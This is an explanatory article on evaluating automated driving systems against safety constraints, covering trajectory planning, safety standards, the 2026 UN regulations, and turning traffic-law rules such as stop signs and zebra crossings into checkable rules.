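# Judging whether an automated driving system's behaviour and intention meet a safety constraint

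## How an automated driving system chooses what to do, and where it is checked

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driving, at least under stated conditions. Engineers call the vehicle it drives the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from other road users. Driver assistance can also steer and brake, but a person must keep supervising it. Under a regulatory text on such assistance, published on EUR-Lex, only an ADS may let the driver disengage, because only an ADS can by definition manage every situation reasonably expected in its operating conditions without further input. Robotaxis are a familiar example. Private fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*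 (2026).

People expect an automated car to stop at stop signs, give way to pedestrians and, more generally, not expose anyone to unreasonable risk. Developers, regulators and crash investigators therefore need ways to check the car's choices against those expectations. Goal evaluation compares an actual, planned or predicted state with a goal or constraint and returns a verdict or a score. How much an evaluator can compare depends on how the system makes its choices.

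### One planning cycle

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five stages in a conventional system: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range scanner) collect raw data. Perception software uses the data to estimate the lanes, objects, positions and speeds in the scene. Prediction software uses that estimate to work out where other road users are likely to go over the next few seconds. The planner then decides where the ego vehicle should be during those seconds, and a controller converts the decision into steering, throttle and braking.

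What the planner hands to the controller is a trajectory, a path with times attached. *SparseDriveV2* (2026), which describes a recent planner, writes it as

$$\tau = \{(x_t, y_t)\}_{t=1}^{T}$$

where $(x_t, y_t)$ is the ego vehicle's location at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step planned. Other designs add the heading or the speed. The planner in *CLOVER* (2026) looks four seconds ahead in half-second steps, so a trajectory there has eight poses, each a position plus a heading. Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan (2025), in *FLoRA*, also look four seconds ahead but at 20 steps per second, which makes 80 steps. The difference matters to anyone who wants to check a plan. At 10 metres per second a car covers 5 metres between two poses of the coarser trajectory, enough to pass right over a stop line, and a checker has to fill in the gap.

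Many planners do not compute a single trajectory. They propose a set of candidates $\mathcal{T}$, give each one a score $s$ in the light of the current observation $o_t$, and pick the winner:

$$\tau^{*} = \arg\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} s(\tau, o_t)$$

The score may reflect safety margins, traffic rules, comfort, progress or closeness to the way people drive.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and is 24 metres from the line in front of a zebra crossing. A pedestrian has just stepped out and will need about five seconds to get across. The planner proposes three candidates:

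| Candidate | What happens within four seconds | Gives way? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | Reaches the line after 2.4 s at 10 m/s | No |
| Ease off at 1 m/s² | Reaches the line after 2.8 s at about 7 m/s | No |
| Brake at 2.5 m/s² | Stops after 4 s, having covered 20 m, 4 m short of the line | Yes |

Holding speed wins on progress. If the score puts giving way first, the third candidate wins, and the car begins to brake.

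The system executes only the first fraction of a second of the chosen trajectory, then senses the scene again and makes a new plan. With a cycle of a tenth of a second, the car would drive about one metre of that 20-metre plan before a new one replaced it. The new plan may be nearly identical, or quite different if the pedestrian has turned back. Because most of each plan is replaced before the car carries it out, a record of plans is different evidence from a record of driving.

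The whole loop implements a policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions. This mapping results from the perception software, the predictions, the candidates and the score, and nobody writes it out in full. Changing any of those four can change what the car does at the crossing.

### Modular and end-to-end systems

In a modular system, each stage passes on a result that an engineer can read. If the car fails to give way to a pedestrian, the engineer can check whether the perception module detected the pedestrian, what path the prediction module output for them, and how the planner scored the braking candidate. Errors still pass from one module to the next. In Kapse's example, a misclassified traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision, but an engineer can trace the fault to its module. An inspector can also see what the planner was built to favour by reading its scoring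 function, because engineers wrote the terms and weights. Many designs also have a decision layer that names the current manoeuvre, such as stopping at a line.

The drawback of separate modules is in how they connect. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that developers may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that planners may work from simplified summaries that discard part of what the sensors picked up. In response, developers of end-to-end systems train one system for the final driving task, from sensor data to driving output.

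As early as 1989, ALVINN fed a 30-by-32 camera image and an 8-by-32 range image into a small neural network with 29 hidden units, whose 46 output units indicated how sharply to turn. It followed roads in simulation and in the real world. Training adjusted the network's connection strengths until it steered correctly, and no line of code expresses the goal of staying on the road.

Training does have an explicit objective that an inspector can read. But imitation of human driving remains the main source of training signal, as Guan and colleagues report, and the objective in imitation is usually to come close to the path that a human driver took, with no reference to pedestrians or crossings. If the trained network gives way at zebra crossings, it does so because the drivers in the data gave way, or because of something that went along with their giving way. *Designing Versatile Samples for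 Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) cites a finding that a policy can do well on open-loop benchmarks, which compare planned paths with recorded ones, just by extrapolating the ego vehicle's current motion. Since a car that is already slowing down will probably keep slowing down, such a policy would produce the right trajectory at many crossings without taking account of who was on them.

The same work identifies a further weakness in networks that output a single trajectory, which is that there are no alternatives to compare it with. An inspector can check whether the trajectory breaks a rule, but cannot see what the system passed over. Direct steering and throttle commands are even harder to assess, because the same command has different consequences at different speeds and in different vehicles.

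Guan and colleagues find that many end-to-end systems still keep readable intermediate results, and that trajectories have become the dominant output, partly because they can be checked for collisions and for leaving the road. Several recent designs have also brought back separate steps for proposing and scoring trajectories, which makes part of the system's goal readable again. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) builds on one such planner, DrivoR, in which one module proposes candidate trajectories and another predicts several sub-scores for each. *CLOVER* also predicts sub-scores, for qualities such as collision avoidance, staying on the drivable area, progress and comfort, and combines them with a fixed formula.

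In *CLOVER*, a neural network estimates the sub-scores from the same internal description of the scene that the rest of the system uses. If that description leaves out the pedestrian, a trajectory straight over the crossing may score very highly for collision avoidance. The inspector could see from the formula what the system rewards, but would still have to check whether the sub-scores were accurate.

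Xiong and colleagues instead add a final layer of readable scoring rules to the driving network. Large driving networks often contain random elements that make their behaviour hard to predict, and explicit rules provide a clear standard for judging the plans they propose. In closed-loop simulations, where the chosen plan actually moves the car, the learned rules selected better plans than expert-written rules or neural scorers did. However, the scoring assumes that the other cars' movements over the next four seconds are known, which is never true on a real road. The scoring layer also can only choose among the plans it receives, so if every candidate drives through the crossing, the chosen plan will too.

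What an inspector can learn about a system depends less than one might expect on whether it is modular or end-to-end. Guan and colleagues suggest asking where to place the interfaces that must stay stable for safety, debugging and evaluation. Merging the stages can still make failures harder to trace, and *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes large learned models as effectively black boxes even to their engineers.

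### Operating conditions and the safe stop

A verdict on an ADS applies only within its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which the developers designed the system. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives place, time of day, environment, traffic and road features as examples of these conditions. A robotaxi's ODD might cover one city's streets in daylight without snow, so a claim that it is safe at zebra crossings would not apply to snow-covered ones. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* explains that the developer must also show that the vehicle detects when the conditions no longer hold.

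According to Standardland's *fallback* entry, fallback begins when the vehicle leaves its ODD or a system failure affects the driving. In either case, a person takes over the driving or the ADS brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Proposed guidance on the new UN rules, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, does not fix where the vehicle stops, which could be in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

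### Three moments of evaluation

Evaluators assess goals at design time, while the car is driving, and after an event, with different information available each time.

At design time, there may be no car to check yet. Simon Burton, then at the car supplier Bosch, explained in the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020) that safety-critical development starts with an analysis that yields the safety goals and requirements engineers use to design and evaluate the system. Nolte and colleagues work through a hypothetical case in which a car approaches a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users, so it would be hazardous for the car to follow the lane too fast to brake in time. They trace the danger to a specification that did not mention hidden areas where a pedestrian might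 be standing. The remedies are to represent such areas in the system's model of the world, to require that the system can respond to hidden pedestrians and, where it learns from data, to label hidden areas in the training data.

All of this is done on paper, and the gap could just as easily have affected a planner with hand-written rules. Nolte and colleagues use the case to argue that much of the difficulty people attribute to AI comes from the open world in which any ADS has to operate. Burton makes the related point that the environment is too complex and changeable for anyone to specify in full beforehand. Tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads add evidence about situations that someone thought of or happened to encounter.

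While the car is driving, evaluation is part of the planning cycle. Many times a second, the scoring step compares candidate futures with goals, using predictions because none of those futures has happened yet. A separate monitor may apply the designers' written constraints. Burton gives the example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a proposal by the company Mobileye for formal rules on which trajectories are valid. Engineers can use these rules both to specify the vehicle's behaviour and to monitor it.

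After a crash, a near miss or a complaint, investigators know what happened as far as it was recorded and have time to think about it, but they see only the one course of events that took place. Designers use their findings. Nolte and colleagues hold that evidence of an underestimated risk must lead to a reassessment and the necessary updates, and that in severe cases the fleet should stay off the road until the developer has fixed the problem.

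In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, which cover the process from the first of these moments to the last. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, fit a system that stores safety-relevant data, and monitor and report on performance after deployment. The rules are not yet in force. A notice issued on 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives countries in one of the two treaties concerned six months to object. The regulation will take effect in those countries at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

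### Behaviour, plan and aim at the zebra crossing

An evaluator can check several things against the same constraint. Suppose the constraint is "give way to a pedestrian on the crossing", and the car in the earlier example did stop 4 metres short of the line.

The ego vehicle's behaviour, meaning what it observably did over time, satisfies the constraint. An evaluator can check this from the positions of the car and pedestrian over time, which a traffic camera could record, without any data from inside the software.

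Checking the plan against the constraint may give a different result from checking the driving. Suppose perception misses a pedestrian in the first cycle and the planner chooses to hold speed. A tenth of a second later, the pedestrian appears in the scene estimate and the planner switches to braking. The first plan broke the constraint, although the driving never did. The reverse can also happen, as when every plan has the car stopping before the line but the road is icy and the car slides onto the crossing. Someone who judges only the driving will miss the late detection in the first case, and in the second may blame the planner's choice when the mistake was in its estimate of grip.

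The system's aim is harder to check. Suppose traffic had backed up to the far side of the crossing, leaving the car no room to clear it, so that the car would have stopped short of the line even without the pedestrian. Its behaviour and plan would both satisfy the constraint, and both would look the same as if the system had been giving way. If the system uses a readable scoring function, an engineer can check whether the term for the pedestrian or the term for the queue counted against the faster candidates. A network that outputs one trajectory has no such terms to inspect, so the evaluator would have to remove the queue, leave the pedestrian in place, and see whether the car still stopped.

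## Safety goals and safety constraints

"Give way to a pedestrian on the crossing" is a safety constraint, a limit that a stakeholder's requirement places on risk or on another aspect of the system, such as its conduct. It is specific enough for an evaluator to apply to a particular drive. The safety goal behind it is a much broader, top-level statement of the harm or risk that the system must avoid, usually something like "do not expose road users to unreasonable risk". To get from the goal to the constraint, engineers need physics and data, but somebody also has to decide how much risk is reasonable and who should bear it.

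### What "safe" means in the industry standards

Most of the vocabulary comes from three industry standards. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares their definitions. In ISO 26262, the 2018 standard on functional safety in road vehicles, safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means physical injury to people. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts", so the definition of safety depends on a social judgement and sets no numerical limit.

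ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, meaning failures or behaviour that departs from the design intent. A brake controller malfunctions if it fails to respond to a command, but not if it correctly carries out a bad design. Koopman and Widen point out that the standard's approach assumes a system that behaves as designed will be safe.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers that gap. It keeps the same definitions of safety and risk but adds hazards that arise from insufficiencies of the intended function, where either the specification is incomplete or the technology cannot do what the specification requires. For example, a camera's technology may be unable to detect a pedestrian against a low sun, which the standard calls the triggering condition. Before release, developers are supposed to keep finding previously unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is reasonable.

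Under UL 4600, a standard specific to autonomous vehicles, a system is safe if the risk left after mitigation is acceptable for the vehicle as a whole, as defined by its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument backed by evidence. Harm includes damage to property, animals and the environment as well as injury to people. The standard also strongly recommends adding up the risks from separate hazards, which ISO 26262 does not explicitly require. But the people who write the safety case decide what "safe" means, and then have to argue that the system meets their definition.

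A newer document, ISO/TS 5083 (2025), gives guidance on designing and validating automated driving systems in particular, and builds on the two ISO standards.

### From a hazard to a requirement

Car makers usually work through hazards one at a time. They rate each by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could still avert the harm. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, with D the strictest. Koopman and Widen note that the third rating is awkward for a vehicle that has no driver to avert the harm.

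The hidden-pedestrian case from Nolte and colleagues can serve as an example. The hazard is driving past the parked vehicles too fast to stop. It becomes a hazardous event when it occurs on a residential street with a person behind a van. The harm could be fatal, the situation occurs daily, and neither the pedestrian nor anyone in the car is well placed to prevent a collision.

The safety goal in that case, to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users, contains no speed, so an engineer has to work one out. Suppose the person comes into view at a sideways distance $y$ from the car's path and moves towards it at speed $w$. They reach the path after $y/w$ seconds. The ADS needs a time $t_r$ to detect them and start braking, and then slows at a rate $a$. If the car is to be stationary before the person gets there, its speed $v$ must satisfy

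$$t_r + \frac{v}{a} \le \frac{y}{w}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v \le a\left(\frac{y}{w} - t_r\right)$$

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the highest permitted speeds are:

| Person stepping out | 1.5 m from the car's path | 2.25 m from the car's path |
|---|---|---|
| Walking at 1.5 m/s | 3 m/s (11 km/h) | 6 m/s (22 km/h) |
| Running at 3 m/s | 0 (the car cannot pass) | 1.5 m/s (5 km/h) |

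The requirement might then read: "When passing parked vehicles that could hide a pedestrian, stay at or below the speed that the formula gives for a person walking at 1.5 m/s." It follows that perception has to detect a half-visible person within the half second, and that the planner should leave a wider gap where the road allows. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the limit for the wider gap falls from 6 m/s to 4 m/s.

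The choice to design for a walker instead of a runner does not come from the formula. Children run out between parked cars, but a vehicle designed to stop for every one of them could hardly use many residential streets. Designing for walkers leaves running children at some risk. Whoever picks 1.5 m/s has decided that this remaining risk is reasonable, and the safety case must include a justification for that decision.

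### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, think that the trouble goes deeper than the choice of a number. They propose treating safety as the satisfaction of a set of constraints, with low total risk as only one of them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Existing definitions tie safety to risk, which combines how likely harm is with how bad it would be.
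2. If total risk is the test, a reduction in harm to some people can make up for an increase in harm to others.
3. Society does not accept every such exchange.
4. Society also expects vehicles to respect limits on conduct, such as traffic law, whatever a calculation of harm might show in their favour.
5. Some losses come from a car's effect on the wider traffic system, and its designers cannot realistically analyse all of these as separate hazards.
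6. An adequate definition of safety must therefore include limits that a low total cannot override.

To support the third premise, they imagine that automation halves total road deaths while doubling the number of pedestrians killed. Suppose a country starts with 1,000 road deaths a year, 150 of them pedestrians:

| Deaths per year | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 150 | 300 |
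| Everyone else | 850 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

In this case, total deaths fall sharply, but pedestrians' share of them rises from 15% to 60%, and each pedestrian's risk doubles. Koopman and Widen expect some stakeholders to object even though net harm has fallen. They make the same point about a system that lowers total deaths but kills more emergency workers attending roadside crashes.

The difference between the two ideas of safety is easy to write down. Minimising total risk means choosing the design $d$ with the lowest

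$$R(d) = \sum_i p_i(d)\, s_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of a harmful event and $s_i$ its severity. Under a set of constraints, a design is acceptable only if

$$g_k(d) \le c_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

where each $g_k$ measures something that a stakeholder cares about and $c_k$ is its limit. If the limits are the old figures of 1,000 deaths in total and 150 pedestrian deaths, the automated system meets the limit on the total with 500 to spare and misses the pedestrian limit by 150. Under this definition the surplus cannot pay for the shortfall.

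People who object to this outcome are probably objecting to accepting more pedestrian deaths in exchange for fewer other deaths. A separate limit expresses that objection more directly than giving pedestrian deaths extra weight in the total. In this example, the weighted total gets worse only if one pedestrian's death counts for more than 4.3 other deaths, which few people would want to defend. Even then, the total would permit the same kind of exchange if it prevented slightly more other deaths for each added pedestrian death.

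The conduct premise is based on traffic law. Koopman and Widen imagine a study showing that cars that roll through stop signs at clear junctions have fewer rear-end collisions and so improve safety on balance. They think people would still see such a car as an unreasonable risk, because its makers had automated a violation of the law. For losses in the wider traffic system, they suggest constraints that designers can apply without calculating the harm. For example, a car would move out of the travel lanes when a fire engine with lights and siren on is nearby, even if its software detects no risk of a collision.

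In their revised definitions, "acceptable" means that the system meets all its safety constraints, as shown by a safety case. Risk covers patterns of losses as well as single events, and the importance of the consequences to stakeholders replaces severity. Loss includes harm to society at large, and a loss counts regardless of who was to blame. They also don't limit the safety case to a given operating environment, as is usual, because a car that meets a sudden downpour outside its operational design domain still has to respond in an acceptably safe way without a driver.

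### Conflict, cost and authority

A definition that requires a system to meet *all* its constraints is difficult to apply when constraints conflict. For example, a system may be unable to obey both "do not cross a solid line" and "make room for an ambulance". Koopman and Widen recognise that drivers sometimes have to break normal road practice to let an emergency vehicle through. Engineers can manage these conflicts by writing the exception into the constraint or ranking one constraint above the other, which is part of turning constraints into formal rules.

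The decision is harder when no available design meets every limit. A regulator might cap both pedestrian deaths and total deaths, and find that every system exceeds one cap or the other. Under Koopman and Widen's definition, none of those systems is acceptable. That answer is clear, but it doesn't help the regulator choose which cap to relax.

The most serious objection is that constraints can increase total deaths. If the country in the example refuses the automated system because of its pedestrian deaths, 500 more people die each year than would have with it. Koopman and Widen accept that constraints may reduce a system's net benefit and possibly even its net safety.

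One reply is that rejecting a design seldom preserves the status quo for good. A developer who knows that pedestrian deaths must not exceed 150 will look for a design that meets the limit, perhaps one with 150 pedestrian deaths and 300 others, which would beat the rejected system on both counts. This reply is persuasive where better pedestrian detection or lower speeds would be enough to meet the limit, but much less so if nobody knows how to build such a design. In that case, the constraint leads to about 42 additional deaths for every month of delay, and its supporters need to be willing to defend that outcome.

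Another reply is that the outcome in the example is unfair, because people who ride in automated cars get most of the benefit while people on foot bear the harm without having agreed to it. Many ethical views give this some weight, but it does not follow that the weight is unlimited. A constraint that held whatever the consequences would be hard to justify to the families of the other 500.

It is also unclear who should set the limits. Koopman and Widen leave this to stakeholders, but passengers, pedestrians, fire departments and car makers will ask for different things, and their definition does not settle whose requirements count. Minimising total risk also requires someone to decide which harms to include and how severe each is, but these choices are less visible in a total. Some institutions name the person responsible, although that does not show whether the person's decision is good.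 For example, the US military's system safety standard, which Koopman and Widen review, defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate acceptance authority is willing to accept.

A legislature or regulator is the natural authority for public roads. In their 2022 report *Automated Vehicles*, the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales treated three issues as matters for public consultation: which safety standard to choose, how to distribute risk fairly and who should set the standard. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 then required the transport secretary to draw up a statement of safety principles.

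### The case for positive risk balance

The main alternative to a set of constraints is positive risk balance, the requirement that automated vehicles leave less risk in traffic than human drivers do. The 2019 industry white paper *Safety First for Automated Driving*, which Koopman and Widen quote, includes in its definition having fewer crashes on average than an average human driver. The idea also appears in a 2017 report by a German government ethics commission, alongside other restrictions, such as a ban on using personal characteristics to choose victims in an unavoidable crash. Of these, the industry mostly took up positive risk balance. When Koopman and Widen wrote, it was the main criterion the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise used to present their safety to the public.

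This criterion has much in its favour. It counts every death equally and concerns outcomes that people care about, and a developer cannot satisfy it by producing documents. It also makes the harm caused by delay visible. A list of constraints can always grow, and each addition may look reasonable on its own while the whole list keeps a life-saving system off the road for years.

The criterion's weak point is the comparison with human drivers. Suppose people have 4 crashes per million miles on city streets and 1 on motorways, and drive the same distance on both, so that their average is 2.5. An ADS that drives only on motorways and has 2 crashes per million miles beats that average, although it crashes twice as often as people do on the same roads. Koopman and Widen say that the difficulty of finding a comparable baseline is a major reason not to use the criterion alone. They add that robotaxis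 as safe as human-driven cars could still increase deaths by drawing passengers away from buses and trains, which are far safer than cars.

Deaths are also too rare for evaluators to compare a fleet with human drivers quickly. If human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Until then, a claim of positive risk balance for deaths has to rely on data from less serious crashes or simulation. Evaluators can detect a failure to give way at crossings much sooner.

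Koopman and Widen list positive risk balance among the constraints that a safety case might include, along with limits on particular risks and on patterns of harm, but they say it is not enough on its own. The practice of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) supports this view. NHTSA looks for specific behaviours or defects associated with a pattern of losses, and has not historically weighed them against a vehicle's overall record. For example, software that rolled through stop signs led to a recall on this basis.

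### What the 2026 UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted global rules for automated driving systems in two versions: UN Regulation No. 185, which is still in its objection period, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The EU, Japan and South Korea belong to this system. A Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether and how to put it into law.

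Both versions share a technical foundation. Its central principle is that an ADS must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), which reports on the January draft. This is a higher standard than average human driving, which includes driving by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

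GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises proposed guidance, describes the "competent and careful driver" as a general concept and says manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it. They may compare the ADS with a reference driver or assess its behaviour, and the guidance favours neither approach. The choice could matter a great deal in the pedestrian example. A manufacturer that compared total deaths with those of a reference population might conclude that its system easily met the standard. One that checked how the system behaved around pedestrians would probably find that it did worse than a careful driver.

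In its comments on the draft, Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, accepted the hypothetical driver as a general concept but considered it insufficient without objective criteria that manufacturers can certify against and regulators can check.

The rules also govern how the ADS drives. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the January draft's requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The ADS must also detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. Like the duty to comply with traffic rules, these requirements work much as Koopman and Widen's constraints do, because a manufacturer does not satisfy them by showing that its cars save lives elsewhere. But the draft sets no numerical performance limits, and the meaning of "cause" is open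 to dispute. In May 2026 the engineering body SAE proposed a clarification, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), under which the manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause of any collision during its road testing. If the ADS had contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the causes.

The manufacturer justifies all this in a safety case, which sets out claims, arguments and evidence. It must also run a safety management system, with regular audits, that covers its own procedures for handling safety from development to use on the road. The authority reviews the safety case and can ask for demonstrations or further tests.

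Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a paperwork exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its product is safe enough. The risk is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Even a willing regulator may struggle with the volume of material. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) suggests giving the regulator a safety case report with the necessary information, because the full safety cases may be impractical to scrutinise.

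According to Consumer Reports, the draft has several tiers of reporting after deployment: prompt notification of the most critical occurrences, a report soon afterwards for significant events, and periodic reports on broader trends. The organisation also wants US regulators to ask for the number of miles driven with the ADS engaged, because ten crashes in one million miles suggest a very different system from ten in fifty million.

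Monitoring can also pick up warning signs before anyone is hurt. A European Commission paper from October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, tested two such indicators on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Both are useful, but they miss dangers that do not involve closing in on something, such as stopping in the path of an ambulance.

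### Why there are few fixed tests

UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule, covers automated lane keeping. The text reproduced by Lexploria refers to tests in an annex and to an inspection of the manufacturer's safety approach for conditions that the tests leave out. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March that the 2026 rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

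Part of the reason is that no list of tests could cover every situation on the open road. The EU's ADS regulation, on EUR-Lex, cites the complexity of these systems as a reason to supplement tests with the manufacturer's documentation. Koopman and Widen say that risk may be spread over a very large number of hazards, each extremely rare. If there were 10,000 such hazards and each turned up once in 100 million miles, a car would meet one every 10,000 miles on average, but a test for any single hazard would address only a ten-thousandth of the problem. An authority learns more by asking how the manufacturer looks for such hazards and what it does when it finds one.

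The rules also have to suit very different products. An authority would learn little about a robotaxi at a zebra crossing from a braking test designed for a motorway system. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, describes the rules as technology-neutral and performance-based. They also have to fit different legal systems. Sidley contrasts EU countries, where authorities test and approve a vehicle before sale, with the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and notes that the draft leaves jurisdictions some flexibility.

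This flexibility makes it harder to compare systems or to prove that one has failed. Federal law requires US safety standards to be specific and objective, which the UN text is not. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and may add a chapter on safety cases. In January, China's representative told the UN drafting body that China's national regulation would build on the draft but add more detailed provisions.

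Regulators are still working out how to assess some of the requirements they have adopted. In September 2026 the UK pointed out that Regulation No. 185 has no specific provisions for assessing some of its requirements, and that some of its assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement. Japan has proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, partly because their failures are hard to reproduce. The group responsible for amendments has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

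## Turning a constraint into a rule that can be checked

A regulator can state a requirement in general terms and ask the manufacturer to explain how its vehicles meet it. Software that checks thousands of hours of driving needs a rule, which is a constraint exact enough to return "satisfied" or "violated" for any trajectory, and often the degree of violation. Many of the constraints come from traffic law, which was written for people who already know what a junction looks like and when a gap in the traffic is big enough.

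### From legal words to a test

Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code deals with stop signs, and Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *You Take the High Road, and I'll Take the Low Road*, chose it as their worked example. A driver must stop behind the line at a junction that has a stop sign and a solid white line across the road, and then wait for a safe gap in the traffic before moving off. An engineer who wants to check this on recorded driving has to pick out the terms and decide what each one means in measurements:

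| Term | What the engineer has to decide | A possible decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | How slow counts as stopped | 0.1 m/s or less |
| Behind the line | Which part of the car, and how far back | Front bumper in the last 3 m before the line |
| Junction with a stop sign | Where the information comes from | The map |
| Safe gap | How long until the next vehicle arrives | At least 6 s |

Nothing in the right-hand column comes from the Highway Code. The limit for "stop" is slightly above zero because the speed estimate can vary while the car is standing still. The engineer also has to list exceptions, such as a police officer waving the car through, and record the assumptions behind each decision. For example, an engineer who uses the map assumes that nobody has put up a new sign since its last update.

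Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, worked out a procedure for doing this with the Highway Code. They take a single clause, rephrase it as a question, write the question as a logical statement that keeps the same terms, and review the result by hand. One of their clauses warns drivers not to get too close to a vehicle they intend to overtake. The question becomes whether the car is less than some set distance from that vehicle at the moment it starts to cross the centre line. Since the code gives no distance, they used the car's stopping distance, which they estimated from a table in the code:

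$$SD = \underbrace{0.300\,v}_{\text{thinking}} + \underbrace{0.058 - 0.011\,v + 0.015\,v^2}_{\text{braking}}$$

with $v$ in miles per hour and $SD$ in metres. At 30 mph this is about 22 metres, so a car that pulls out 15 metres behind the other vehicle fails. That is sensible in their test scenario, where the vehicle ahead has parked or broken down. Behind a vehicle doing 25 mph, which also needs some distance to stop, the same threshold is very cautious.

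This check applies at one moment. Other rules have to hold throughout a drive, or for a period before or after some event. For example, a car must have been indicating for five seconds before it enters an exit lane. Some clauses take far more work to formalise, such as the code's rule that drivers should make sure the road is sufficiently clear ahead before overtaking. Harper and colleagues had to model the whole manoeuvre to work out how much clear road is needed. That distance depends on how quickly the car overtakes, and an outside checker may not know what the car was planning. If the checker assumes a slow overtake, it will report violations by cars that had ample room for a quick one.

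It helps to first write the constraint in a form that both lawyers and programmers can read. In *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road for Automated Driving*, Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues propose sentences of the form "IF … you MUST …", with an optional "UNLESS" for exceptions. The wording also shows which rules can be tested. After "make sure that", the writer must name something verifiable, such as the road being clear. Rules that use "be aware that" can't be verified from the driving.

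### A German zebra crossing

*An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on recording the assumptions. In its method, the Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis, developers start from sources such as the traffic code and analyse what these require. They then build an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the things in a scene and the relations between them, and add rules that lead from facts about the scene to permitted manoeuvres. Reasoning software checks that the rules are consistent with each other, and experts judge whether the resulting behaviour is right.

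Their example is section 26 of the German Road Traffic Regulation, which covers pedestrian crossings. A car approaches a zebra crossing and a pedestrian is about to step onto it. Salem and colleagues analyse the case in the four steps that German lawyers use:

1. **Premise.** Which duties does section 26 place on the driver here?
2. **Definition.** Drivers must give way to pedestrians who foreseeably intend to use a crossing. Stripes on the road mark a valid crossing, and a blue sign indicates it.
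3. **Subsumption.** The stripes and the sign are present, and the pedestrian is near the crossing. The developers assume that being near it signals an intention to cross.
4. **Result.** The driver must approach at moderate speed and stop if necessary.

The formal rules follow the same reasoning. If the car has detected the stripes and the sign and is near them, there is a valid crossing. If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it, the pedestrian intends to cross. If the pedestrian intends to cross, the car must stay in its lane and stop. The law refers to the pedestrian's intention, which no sensor can measure, so the developers use the pedestrian's position instead.

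The replacement fails in a second scenario, in which the pedestrian crosses the road between the car and the zebra crossing, a short distance from the crossing. This pedestrian is not in the zone next to the crossing, so the software does not infer an intention to cross. It concludes that the car should continue at its desired speed, and the car hits the pedestrian even though the rules are logically consistent.

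Salem and colleagues repaired the specification by dropping the condition about location, so that the presence of a pedestrian is enough to make the car stop. German courts have in some cases accepted that pedestrians may cross without using the markings, which supports this change. But the car now stops for everyone who stands on the pavement near a crossing, including people waiting for a friend. To avoid this, a further version would have to account for something like the pedestrian's posture.

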